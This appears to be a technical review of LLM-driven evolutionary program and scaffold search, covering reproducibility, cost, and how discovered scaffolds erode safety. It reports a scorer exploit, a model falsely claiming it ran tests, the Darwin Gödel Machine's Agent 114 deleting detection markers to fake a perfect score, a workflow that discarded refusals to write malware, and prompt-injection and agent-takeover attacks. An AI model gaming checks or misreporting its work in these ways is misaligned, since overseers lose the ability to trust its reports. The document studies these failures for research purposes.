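| AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
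| EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a single search run and the best choice if the search can be run 40 times. The best-of-40 results in the last column are less certain than the averages in the middle column, which use all 40 runs. Each strategy has only one best-of-40 result, and a single lucky run can determine it.

Repeating the search also exposed a scorer exploit. In a task about scheduling 100 database transactions, the scorer never checked that a program had scheduled all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one and scored about four times as high as the best earlier result. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced this exploit, so a researcher who ran the search once would have had a 5% chance of seeing it.

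### What the prompt contributes

Gideoni and colleagues offer two explanations for why simple and complex methods perform similarly. One is that success often depends on knowledge that people put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice to vary the circle sizes, use the corners and edges, and take special care with the optimiser. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with those hints and in one of three without them. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three hinted runs one time in five.

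The hints in ShinkaEvolve's prompt didn't help the baselines. With that prompt, independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the prompt was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt isn't necessarily fair, because the wording can suit one method better than another.

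A clearer case comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which Georgiev and his co-authors asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of q² points, these are sets for which every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a known solution left out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but gave it no method for building one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it to within a smaller term. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

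### What the search space contributes

The other explanation is that the way people formulate a problem limits how good any solution can be. The uncertainty inequality is the best example. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes the frequencies that make up f, and it asks how close to zero both can stop being negative. AlphaEvolve and the three methods in the comparison all built f from a fixed formula:

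```
f(x) = [a_0 H_0(z) + a_1 H_4(z) + a_2 H_8(z) + ...] * e^(-pi x^2)
where z = sqrt(2 pi) * x and each H_n is a standard polynomial of degree n
```

The original formulation set every coefficient after a_3 to zero. With so few numbers to choose, all the methods reached 0.3521, a small improvement on the earlier 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed coefficients up to a_7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical problems. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same budget. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the original searches had.

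Shrinking a search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the radius of each circle to 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. These tests show that people can raise or lower the best score a search can reach by changing the formulation. They don't establish that all methods get equally close to that score when it is high, and the results for the second autocorrelation inequality suggest they may not.

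The search for KV cache policies by Poudel and colleagues fits the same pattern. Early versions levelled off at 83.6 on the RULER benchmark while discarding only 12% of the cache. The team then reviewed the research literature, chose new signals for rating tokens and changed how the policy selected them. The new starting program scored about 91.2 while discarding 83% of the cache, before the search changed it. The search then adjusted the weights on two of the three signals and added about 0.2 points. Most of the credit for the final policy therefore belongs to the team's reformulation.

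Ordinary numerical tuning can also account for gains that a paper might credit to the language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and let a standard optimiser adjust only their numerical constants, with 24 scored trials per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared the tuned program with the run's final winner in 15 cases, and it matched or beat the winner in 13. In the later rounds on such problems, the model may be choosing constants that a standard optimiser could choose for less money.

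### The reply from Hill Sampling

Gideoni and colleagues claimed only that simple methods are competitive. Beck and colleagues object that these baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the domains tested. The nine-problem table supports this objection, since neither baseline beats both systems on any problem, but the objection doesn't refute the original claim.

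Hill Sampling is a very simple method with no archive. In each round, the model independently writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. On circle packing, a run of 14 rounds with an open-weight model reached 2.635983085, the highest sum from a published method under a scorer that allows no overlap. This beat ThetaEvolve's result by less than 0.00000001.

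This seems to contradict Lange and colleagues' finding that always building on the top scorer leads to a plateau. The number of attempts may explain the difference. Fourteen rounds of 512 edits make 7,168 attempts, whereas ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run used 150. A search that tries hundreds of edits per parent may not need an archive as much to keep its ideas varied, though neither paper tested this directly.

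Beck and colleagues ran each method three times on each of three problems. On the Erdős problem, they found no significant benefit from adding separate populations, varied examples and other common features to Hill Sampling. They did not rerun AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve under matched conditions, so they compared their results with those systems' published scores. On sums and differences of sets, their best result in the main comparison was 1.1095, lower than the 1.1237 that Gideoni and colleagues got from independent sampling with a different model.

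The paper's evidence on hints is also mixed. Removing the hints and starting code left the best circle packing unchanged but clearly worsened the Erdős results. For the sets problem, the starting code taken from earlier work was misleading because it searched integers below 250, while the best known sets spread over millions. In a separate run, the researchers removed that code, described the right kind of set, switched to another model and allowed more time per program. The score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's, but because they made all four changes at once, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

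### Whether scaffold search repays its cost

A search can produce a real improvement that isn't worth its cost. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou studied this in ADAS-style searches. They first varied which earlier scaffolds the meta-agent could see. When it saw every earlier design, as in Hu and colleagues' work, its scaffolds averaged 52.2% accuracy on held-out tests across four datasets. The average was 55.9% when it saw only seven hand-made designs, and so could not learn from its own attempts, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best designs so far. The best hand-made scaffold scored 49.0%. These are averages of three runs, so the gap between 55.9% and 55.2% means little, but the results show no sign that the meta-agent learned from its full history.

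They then compared the cost per correct answer. Let D be the cost of the search, c_h and c_d the cost per question of the hand-made and discovered scaffolds, and a_h and a_d their accuracies. After n questions:

```
hand-made:   c_h / a_h
discovered:  (D + n * c_d) / (n * a_d)
equal when   n = D / (a_d * c_h / a_h - c_d)
```

Suppose a $300 search finds a scaffold that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% but also raises the cost per question from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. Judged by cost per correct answer, the search repays its cost after 450,000 questions. If the new scaffold costs 1.2 cents per question, the search never repays its cost, because each correct answer costs more to produce than with the hand-made scaffold, even before counting the $300.

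In the experiments, the search broke even after about 15,000 questions on two datasets, DROP (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge), and only when the meta-agent ignored its earlier designs. It never repaid its cost on the other two datasets. On one of these, a set of mathematics questions in several languages called MGSM, the discovered scaffolds raised accuracy from 38.4% to over 50%. The calculation assumes that users can get any correct answer equally easily by buying another attempt, which suits tasks where they can check answers with little effort. Where a wrong answer has serious consequences or is hard to detect, a gain of more than ten points could be worth paying for. The figures also depend on 2025 prices.

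### What prevents repetition

Fixing the random seed makes ordinary software repeatable, but a search that calls a commercial language model has randomness outside the user's control. *Habitats* (2026), a paper on evolving goals for agents, reports its seeds for the environment and the learning algorithm but passes none to the Gemini service, so it does not claim that its results can be repeated exactly. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) measured the effect by running one search eight times with the same search seed and initial programs. The runs solved between 63.3 and 68.3 of 120 tasks on average, and the scores differed on 23 tasks.

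Holding the initial programs fixed can also make a result look more consistent than it is. In a smaller version of that search, four repetitions from one set of initial programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 tasks. When each repetition started from newly generated programs, the standard deviation was 2.24 tasks.

Open-weight models allow much closer control because users can run them on their own machines. Beck and colleagues gave every model response its own seed and used a setting that keeps the output from changing with how the server groups requests. Even then, a candidate with a five-second time limit may finish on a fast processor and fail on a slow one.

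Outsiders may be unable to attempt the same run with a closed system such as AlphaEvolve. Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun a search that used it. A newer model is an imperfect substitute because its training data may include the published solution. Gideoni and colleagues addressed this problem by using models whose training data ended in January 2025, before the AlphaEvolve white paper appeared.

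Missing prompts are just as serious. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a model repeatedly edit programs in 30 separate chains of 300 steps for each of four prompts. One prompt led to an average of 140 different program structures per chain, and another led to 1.7. Chains with the same prompt behaved much alike. Readers can therefore reproduce the general behaviour of a search if they have the prompt, even if the individual programs differ, but they might run a very different search if they have to guess it.

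### How many experiments are enough

Georgiev and colleagues are more optimistic. They acknowledge that randomness makes repetition harder, but they expect their results to be "fully reproducible with the information given and enough experiments". They released a repository with code for some of the experiments. Their claim is well supported for one autocorrelation problem, on which they ran AlphaEvolve many times, including 100 runs with the smallest amount of parallel computing. The cheapest way to beat the earlier record on that problem was to run a cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars in total.

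It is harder to assess for the difficult problems, because "enough" could be any number. If each run succeeds with probability p, then:

```
runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
```

If a single run succeeds with probability p = 1/3, as in ShinkaEvolve's runs without hints, eight runs give at least a 95% chance of one success. If p is 1%, that takes 299 runs, or about $6,000 at $20 per run. A few failed runs are therefore hard to interpret. Even when p is one third, three runs in a row fail about 30% of the time. Others can test the claim only if researchers report how many runs they made and how many succeeded. Reproducing a result may also depend on the model, since the cheap model in the Nikodym experiments never found the most elaborate constructions.

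### The minimum record of a run

Gideoni and colleagues ask researchers who announce a discovery to disclose the domain knowledge and search setup behind it. Oved and colleagues want scores for different numbers of runs and rounds instead of a single total. Together with the obstacles to repetition, these recommendations suggest the following minimum record:

| What to record | What a reader can do with it |
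|---|---|
| The final object or program, and the exact scorer with its tolerances | Check validity without rerunning the search |
| Prompts, hints and starting programs, and every change people made to the scorer or search space between runs | Separate human contributions from those of the search |
| Model version, sampling settings, seeds and dates | Repeat the run, or identify what has changed since |
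| Hardware, software versions and time limits | Score the candidates under the same conditions |
| Each candidate's code, parent, prompt, model response, score and errors | Trace the lineage and find where the gains came from |
| The number of runs, including failed and abandoned ones, with all final scores | Estimate the chance of success |
| The budget in tokens, money and scored candidates | Compare the cost with other methods |
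| A simple baseline with the same model, search space and budget, and its prompt | Judge whether the search method caused the success |

Most of these records take little extra work to keep, because the system produces them during the run anyway. Pelleriti and colleagues collected such records for 121 runs of four search systems, covering 10,672 programs and 18,400 model calls, and converted them to one format. They excluded runs whose programs they could not rescore with the original scorer. Saved model responses are especially useful after a provider withdraws a model, because a reader can still apply the recorded edits, score the results and confirm that the lineage leads to the winning program. This check can't show how likely the search was to succeed.

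Repeated runs and a baseline are the expensive parts of the record. A group that can afford only one run can still publish the other parts and claim a valid result, as long as it does not credit the search method for that result.

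## What a discovered scaffold changes in a tested model

Developers mostly test a language model for safety by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. If a customer later runs a search and installs the winning scaffold, the model's weights stay the same, but the scaffold changes what the model reads and what happens to its answers. A model that refused a harmful request in testing may never see the whole request inside the scaffold, or the scaffold may discard its refusal.

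Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, divide a scaffold into four parts and let a search edit all of them. An edit to any of the four could change how a tested model behaves:

| Part of the scaffold | What it contains | What an edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent's identity, background knowledge and goals | Drop a safety instruction |
| Process | The order of steps, checks and stopping rules | Split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or discard a refusal |
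| Tools | The actions and scripts available to the agent | Turn a harmful reply into a harmful action |
| Memory | What the agent stores and looks up | Fill the prompt with examples of going ahead |

A search scored only on task success does not select for safety, and may even select against it. If every scoring task is harmless, every refusal counts as a failure, so an edit that reduces refusals can only help the score.

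*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) used benchmarks that measure only capabilities, and it suggests adding safety tests that each new agent must pass before it produces the next. Zhang and colleagues warn that their search could amplify misaligned behaviour over many generations if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but the two benchmarks that guided the search measured coding. Safety rules written into the scaffold are especially vulnerable because the agent can edit them, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards where it can't.

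### Capability gains after a test

A new scaffold can also make a model more capable than its test suggested. Zhang and colleagues showed this by running the winning scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search with two other models. The scores are for 200 tasks:

| Model | Starting scaffold | Discovered scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
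| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

With the starting scaffold, the three models scored within 4 points of one another, which is about the standard error of a difference between two such scores, so the test hardly distinguished them. With the discovered scaffold, they were up to 26.5 points apart, and o3-mini went from first place to last. A weak scaffold therefore understates each model's capability by a different amount, and a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

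This matters most when people rely on a low score for reassurance, for example when a developer wants to show that a model can't carry out a dangerous task. A scaffold written by an older model tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with no further training. The original search took about two weeks and was expensive, but anyone with the resulting code can try it on a newer model for the price of running it. The edits were also fairly general. The new scaffold could view a file by line and replace short passages, made several attempts at a task, and used a model to choose among them.

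The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point, though. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Zhang and colleagues call it "intentionally lightweight" and say they kept it simple so that any improvement would be clear. An experienced tester would probably have included finer editing and repeated attempts from the beginning. The agent that the search found performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent with independently checked results, but worse than the best proprietary ones. If a tester's own scaffold had already brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 50%, the discovered scaffold would have added 9.5 points, and the tester's estimate would have been off by that amount instead of 40.5.

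Gains are smaller when discovered scaffolds are compared with human-designed ones. In *ReCreate*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scaffolds for GPT-5-mini from a minimal start, using records of where earlier attempts had gone wrong. These scaffolds averaged 66.2% across 13 test sets, compared with 60.1% for the best of three standard human designs. On bugs from Django, a web framework, the scores were closer, at 60.2% and 58.8%. The human designs were general prompting methods rather than specialised products, so a well-equipped tester may see even smaller gains.

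The model that writes the scaffold also matters. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write its own scaffolds, those scaffolds failed to beat the human designs in most domains. An old model's usable capability may therefore rise each time a better model becomes available to write scaffolds for it.

### Safety scores in three standard scaffolds

The largest controlled comparison of safety scores with and without scaffolds comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study gave six models 2,617 test items, first directly and then through three scaffolds, and registered its main hypotheses in advance. After exclusions, it had 60,112 scored answers. The items came from four sources:

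- **BBQ** tests for social bias, often with questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell.
- **TruthfulQA** asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench** mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful.
- **A sycophancy test** checks whether a model adopts the opinion that the user has expressed.

The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the first answer, after which the first may revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate worker call and has a final call combine the results. The table gives the change from direct answers in percentage points:

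| Model | Safe answers without a scaffold | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | -2.3 | -0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | -2.0 | -1.3 | -15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | -0.8 | -3.9 | -6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | -2.8 | -3.9 | -6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | -15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

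Across all models, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as practically equal. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Most of that fall is a loss of accuracy. The share of correct answers on TruthfulQA dropped from 83.5% to 64.2%, and because about a third of all the answers come from this test, that drop accounts for about 6 of the 7.3 points. A wrong answer to a trivia question is a milder failure than help with a crime, but both have equal weight in the overall score.

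Gringras traces the problem to how map-reduce passes on a question. Three of the tests are multiple-choice, and the workers almost never received the answer options. The final call saw the options and had to fit the workers' findings to them. In a separate experiment on 220 matched questions, models scored 5 to 20 points higher on the bias, truthfulness and sycophancy items when they answered in their own words, although the study scored those answers with a model judge and the multiple-choice ones by matching letters. Losing the options alone therefore doesn't obviously explain a lower score. Scores probably drop when the final call turns the workers' findings into a choice. A scaffold that gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers scored almost exactly the same as direct answers.

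The averages also hide opposite changes in individual models. Map-reduce changed the average score on the sycophancy test by only +0.4 points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A company that relied on the average would be wrong about both models. Gringras therefore concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test, and the data support this even though the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes.

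The study provides less evidence about discovered scaffolds because none of its three scaffolds came from a search. They follow standard patterns, and the critic's instructions were to look for unsafe, biased and sycophantic answers. Nothing in a search for higher coding scores would favor such a critic. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and it used a tool in 24% of the runs with complete logs. In the other runs it called the model once, so the small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that act on files and websites. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main tool for building the software. Leaving it out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

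### A workflow that lost its refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), tested a scaffold that a search had produced. They use "misevolution" for harmful side effects when an agent improves itself, and they looked for it in changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of calls).

For the workflow route, they used AFlow, a search method that builds a tree of candidate workflows and scores each by running it. The search started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of small and harmless programming tasks. Shao and colleagues then gave the first and the best workflow requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark:

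| Workflow | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Best workflow found | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Best workflow with a safety instruction added | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow looks harmless. It generates three answers independently, and an "ensemble" step picks the best. In one example, that step chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating the communication. A step that rewards complete answers will tend to discard refusals for the same reason.

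The figures suggest that the new workflow produced more harmful code almost entirely because the model refused fewer requests. Of the requests it did not refuse, 85% led to harmful code before the search (54.4 / 63.7) and 88% did after it (83.1 / 94.4).

Simple arithmetic shows how sampling several answers can do this. If each call refuses with probability 0.363, the calls are independent, and the last step chooses any answer over a refusal, then:

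```
chance that all three calls refuse = 0.363^3 = 0.048
```

That is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence. Shao and colleagues ran the model with little randomness, so three answers to the same request would often agree. If they always agreed, the refusal rate would stay at 36.3%. Changes to the prompts may also have lowered the refusal rate, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the ensemble's.

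The result also comes from a single search with one model and one safety benchmark, and the model refused only about a third of the requests to begin with. It shows that a search on harmless tasks can produce a much less safe system, but how often this happens is unknown. Telling the ensemble step to pay attention to safety recovered only 7.5 of the 30.7 points by which refusals had dropped, which suggests that a short instruction is a poor substitute for a workflow that preserves the model's refusals.

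### Risks carried by tools and memory

A scaffold can also store things that cause problems later. To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an archive and could save its code as a reusable tool. It then unpacked a second archive, which might contain a malicious file path that writes outside the intended folder. Across 25 pairs and eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The lowest rate, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 56%.

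In 34.5% of cases the saved tool had a vulnerability. In another 31% the tool was sound, but the agent applied it without making a check that the new situation required. Someone who reviewed only the tool's code would have missed nearly half of the unsafe outcomes. The figures don't show how much of the risk comes from reuse, because models also write insecure code from scratch. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test.

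Agents were even worse at checking other people's code. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious passages in copies of eight popular software projects, then had agents turn each sample into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the samples. Adding one instruction to assess the project's safety before starting raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%. The models could evidently spot many of the problems but did not look for them unless told to. Most of the protection therefore came from one line of the prompt, which a search could delete without lowering the scaffold's score on harmless projects.

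The memory experiment left the model's weights and the safety test unchanged. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the malicious requests in RedCode-Gen, compared with 99.4% before. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fixing ordinary bugs doesn't teach an agent to write malware, so the advice on finishing coding tasks probably made it less likely to refuse. Adding a note that the summaries were only for reference raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

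Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's answers stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its answers had become much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning.

The remaining route, retraining a model on data it has generated, also reduced safety in all the models that Shao and colleagues tested this way. But retraining changes the model's weights, which a scaffold search does not do.

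### Searches that score safety

If searches produce less safe scaffolds because safety isn't part of the score, adding it should help, and several groups have found that it does. Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder uses an evolutionary search to find multi-agent scaffolds for safety. Gringras reports that it improved safety by 79.4%. This figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a relative increase of that size could be a rise from 10% to about 18% or from 50% to about 90%.

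Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, give much more detail. Their method adapts AFlow by adding an opponent. One model designs a system of several agents, and a second model, the adversary, tries to make the system do harm by taking over one agent and rewriting its instructions. The adversary makes 25 attempts on each design, and the five most damaging go back to the designer. The search maximises:

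```
quality of the output without an attack + w * safety under the strongest attacks
```

Model judges rate both terms from one to five, and w was 1 in the experiments. GPT-5.1 designed the systems, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The starting systems already had common defences, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. The next table shows safety under the five strongest attacks:

| Environment | Starting system | System found by MaMa |
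|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Output quality stayed about the same or improved. In many of the new designs, one agent must request an action, a second must draft it and a third must approve it before the system acts. The AFlow search in Shao and colleagues' experiment did not reward keeping such a check, because its score covered only programming tasks.

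Quality fell when the designer had to plan for more than one compromised agent. With three, the personal assistant's quality score dropped from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety score rose only from 4.0 to 4.2.

*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness mostly as a system's ability to keep answering correctly while someone feeds it malicious prompts, false memories or misleading tool instructions. Its search rewards correct answers, penalizes cost, and gives credit when another language model, used as a monitor, flags few safety violations and internal failures.

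Averaged over four benchmarks, the resulting systems scored 74.3% normally and 72.1% under attack. AFlow's score fell from 71.5% to 57.3%. A single model call scored 58.0% normally and 50.4% under attack, so the attacks cut the gain from AFlow's search roughly in half, from 13.5 points to 6.9.

Removing the monitor's written diagnoses from AutoRAS lowered its systems' accuracy on MMLU under attack from 82.4% to 71.9%. Putting too much weight on robustness also lowered accuracy, because the systems became overly defensive.

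### When the safety score is wrong

A search that maximises a safety score also selects for the scorer's errors, as it would with any other score. An adversary that misses a weakness makes a design look safer than it is. Suppose an attack works, but the adversary has only a 2% chance of finding it on each attempt:

```
chance of missing it in 25 attempts = 0.98^25 = 0.60
```

If ten designs share that weakness, about six of them will appear not to have it. The search then favors those six over the four whose weakness was detected, although all ten are equally unsafe.

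Testing the winner with new attacks and a different scorer shows how much of the gain is real. Nöther and colleagues did this in two ways. In the targeted attack, the adversary had to make a particular agent perform a particular harmful action, and fixed rules decided whether it had succeeded. In the injection attack, malicious instructions arrived through the output of a tool, a method the search had never used. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the starting defences and against MaMa's systems:

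| Environment | Targeted: starting defences | Targeted: MaMa | Injection: starting defences | Injection: MaMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.5% | 17.0% | 21.1% | 0.7% |
| Personal assistant | 39.5% | 15.0% | 46.3% | 24.5% |
| Financial articles | 9.0% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Code generation | 46.7% | 24.8% | 10.3% | 9.7% |

The targeted results are the best evidence that the safety gains are more than a judge's mistake, since no judge was involved. The injection results are mixed. For code generation, MaMa made almost no difference, and marking tool output as data, on top of the starting defences, did slightly better at 7.9%. The financial system calls its tools only at the end, so the attack could not work there, whichever defence was used. In the worst cases, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, which is far too many for an assistant with access to a bank account.

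In AutoRAS, a design can score better by causing fewer failures or by causing failures that the monitor misses. The monitor's judgements matched people's in 94.9% of 900 cases, but those cases came from 100 ordinary runs, and a long search may find the kinds of run that the monitor misjudges. The accuracy figures are safer evidence because they don't depend on the monitor. Yue and colleagues also report only a mild loss against stronger attacks that were absent from the search, and they limit their claim to the kinds of attack they tested.

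MaMa measures harm when an agent has been taken over, and AutoRAS measures correct answers under attack. Neither score covers the refusals that AFlow's workflow lost, so a system could do well on both and still write malware for any user who asked.

A refusal test would close that gap but needs careful scoring. Of the 500 XSTest and OR-Bench items that Gringras used, 375 are harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 are harmful, so a scaffold that never refused would score 75%. Without a scaffold, the models wrongly refused 30.9% of the harmless requests, so a search could raise the combined score considerably just by making refusals rarer. Scoring the harmful requests separately would expose this. The method of recognising refusals also matters. Gringras found that matching keywords instead of using a model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory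 findings. A search guided by keywords could select a scaffold that opens with an apology and then helps anyway.

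## Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can find such proofs for a realistic AI system, because the effect of a change such as a new tool depends on the model and the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues replaces the proof with tests on coding benchmarks.

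### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search starts from one simple coding agent, and each round adds at most one new agent:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task. It picks one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and writes it up as a programming task.
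3. The parent carries out that task on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the search discards it.

The search weights parents as ShinkaEvolve does, but it compares each score with a fixed 0.5 instead of the archive's median. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to about 0.045 after it has produced ten working children. A childless agent that solves 20% has roughly the same weight, so the search keeps returning to weaker agents.

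Zhang and colleagues use o1 to analyse the parent's logs because it reasoned better than the other models available, although they describe the parent as analysing its own logs. The parent writes each change, but o1 decides what to change. On SWE-bench Verified, o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, so it could propose changes with the answers built in. The researchers inspected the logs and the modifications and found no sign of this.

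The agent can edit the Python code that contains its prompts, tools and workflow. It can't edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions given to o1, and the language models' weights stay frozen. Zhang and colleagues left the search process fixed to save computation, not as a safeguard. They expect that evolving it too could take exponentially more computation.

### How much self-editing added

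The DGM's gains over 80 rounds, from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, could come from several parts of its design. To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts removed or changed. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
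|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without self-editing gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Self-editing may account for the difference, but the two versions ran for the same number of rounds at different costs. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 with self-editing and $10,000 without it. The larger sum would have paid for about twice as many rounds without self-editing, although that version's gains tapered off early. On Polyglot, the 10-point difference amounts to five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang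 and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the other versions.

Removing the archive did far more damage, because one bad change then becomes the starting point for everything that follows. The archive let the search recover from such changes, and the lineage of the winning SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored below their parents.

Many of the successful changes are ordinary engineering. A large group of later agents built on a command that replaces short passages and makes no change if the passage occurs more than once. Another change makes the agent reject its own solution if it is empty or changes only test files. Some improvements may be specific to one model, though. The winner of the Polyglot search, which ran on o3-mini, gained only about one point over the starting agent when o3-mini was replaced with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

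### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also tried the search on a safety problem. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes imitated a tool call in text instead of making one. In one log, it wrote that it had run a test suite and listed six passing tests, but it had run nothing.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of every real tool call. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for a log with no invented tool use, and only then could it earn up to one more for using real tools each time it called the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.

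The instructions told the agents not to change the markers, and the researchers hid the checking code from them. Exploits were more frequent when the agents could see that code.

The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two agents that stood out. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67. Agents in its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several fixes for invented calls, such as deleting them from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues consider this real but partial progress.

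Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Its code recorded tool calls in a new format, without the markers the detector looked for, so the detector would find nothing even if the model was still inventing tool calls.

The archive kept the edit behind each agent, which made the cause easy to identify. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what first made them suspicious. The edit they print deletes the lines that wrote the four markers and adds the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". It would look like routine tidying if the agent had not been told to leave the markers alone. The edit broke that instruction, but it doesn't show that the agent meant to defeat a check whose code it couldn't see.

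This case was also easy to review because the reviewer had two edits to read and knew which markers to look for. A subtler agent might make several edits that each look sensible, keeping the markers but failing to log some tool calls. It might score 1.7 instead of a perfect 2, which would attract less attention. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone reading the lineage would notice.

The researchers kept the checking code out of the agent's reach but made the mistake of relying on markers written by code that the agent could edit. Recording tool calls outside the agent's code would have prevented this tampering.

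### Selecting agents by their descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a finished search, they compared the score the DGM would use with the best score among the agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. On SWE-bench, an agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Noise in the scores probably weakened the correlation, since many agents had attempted only a few tasks.

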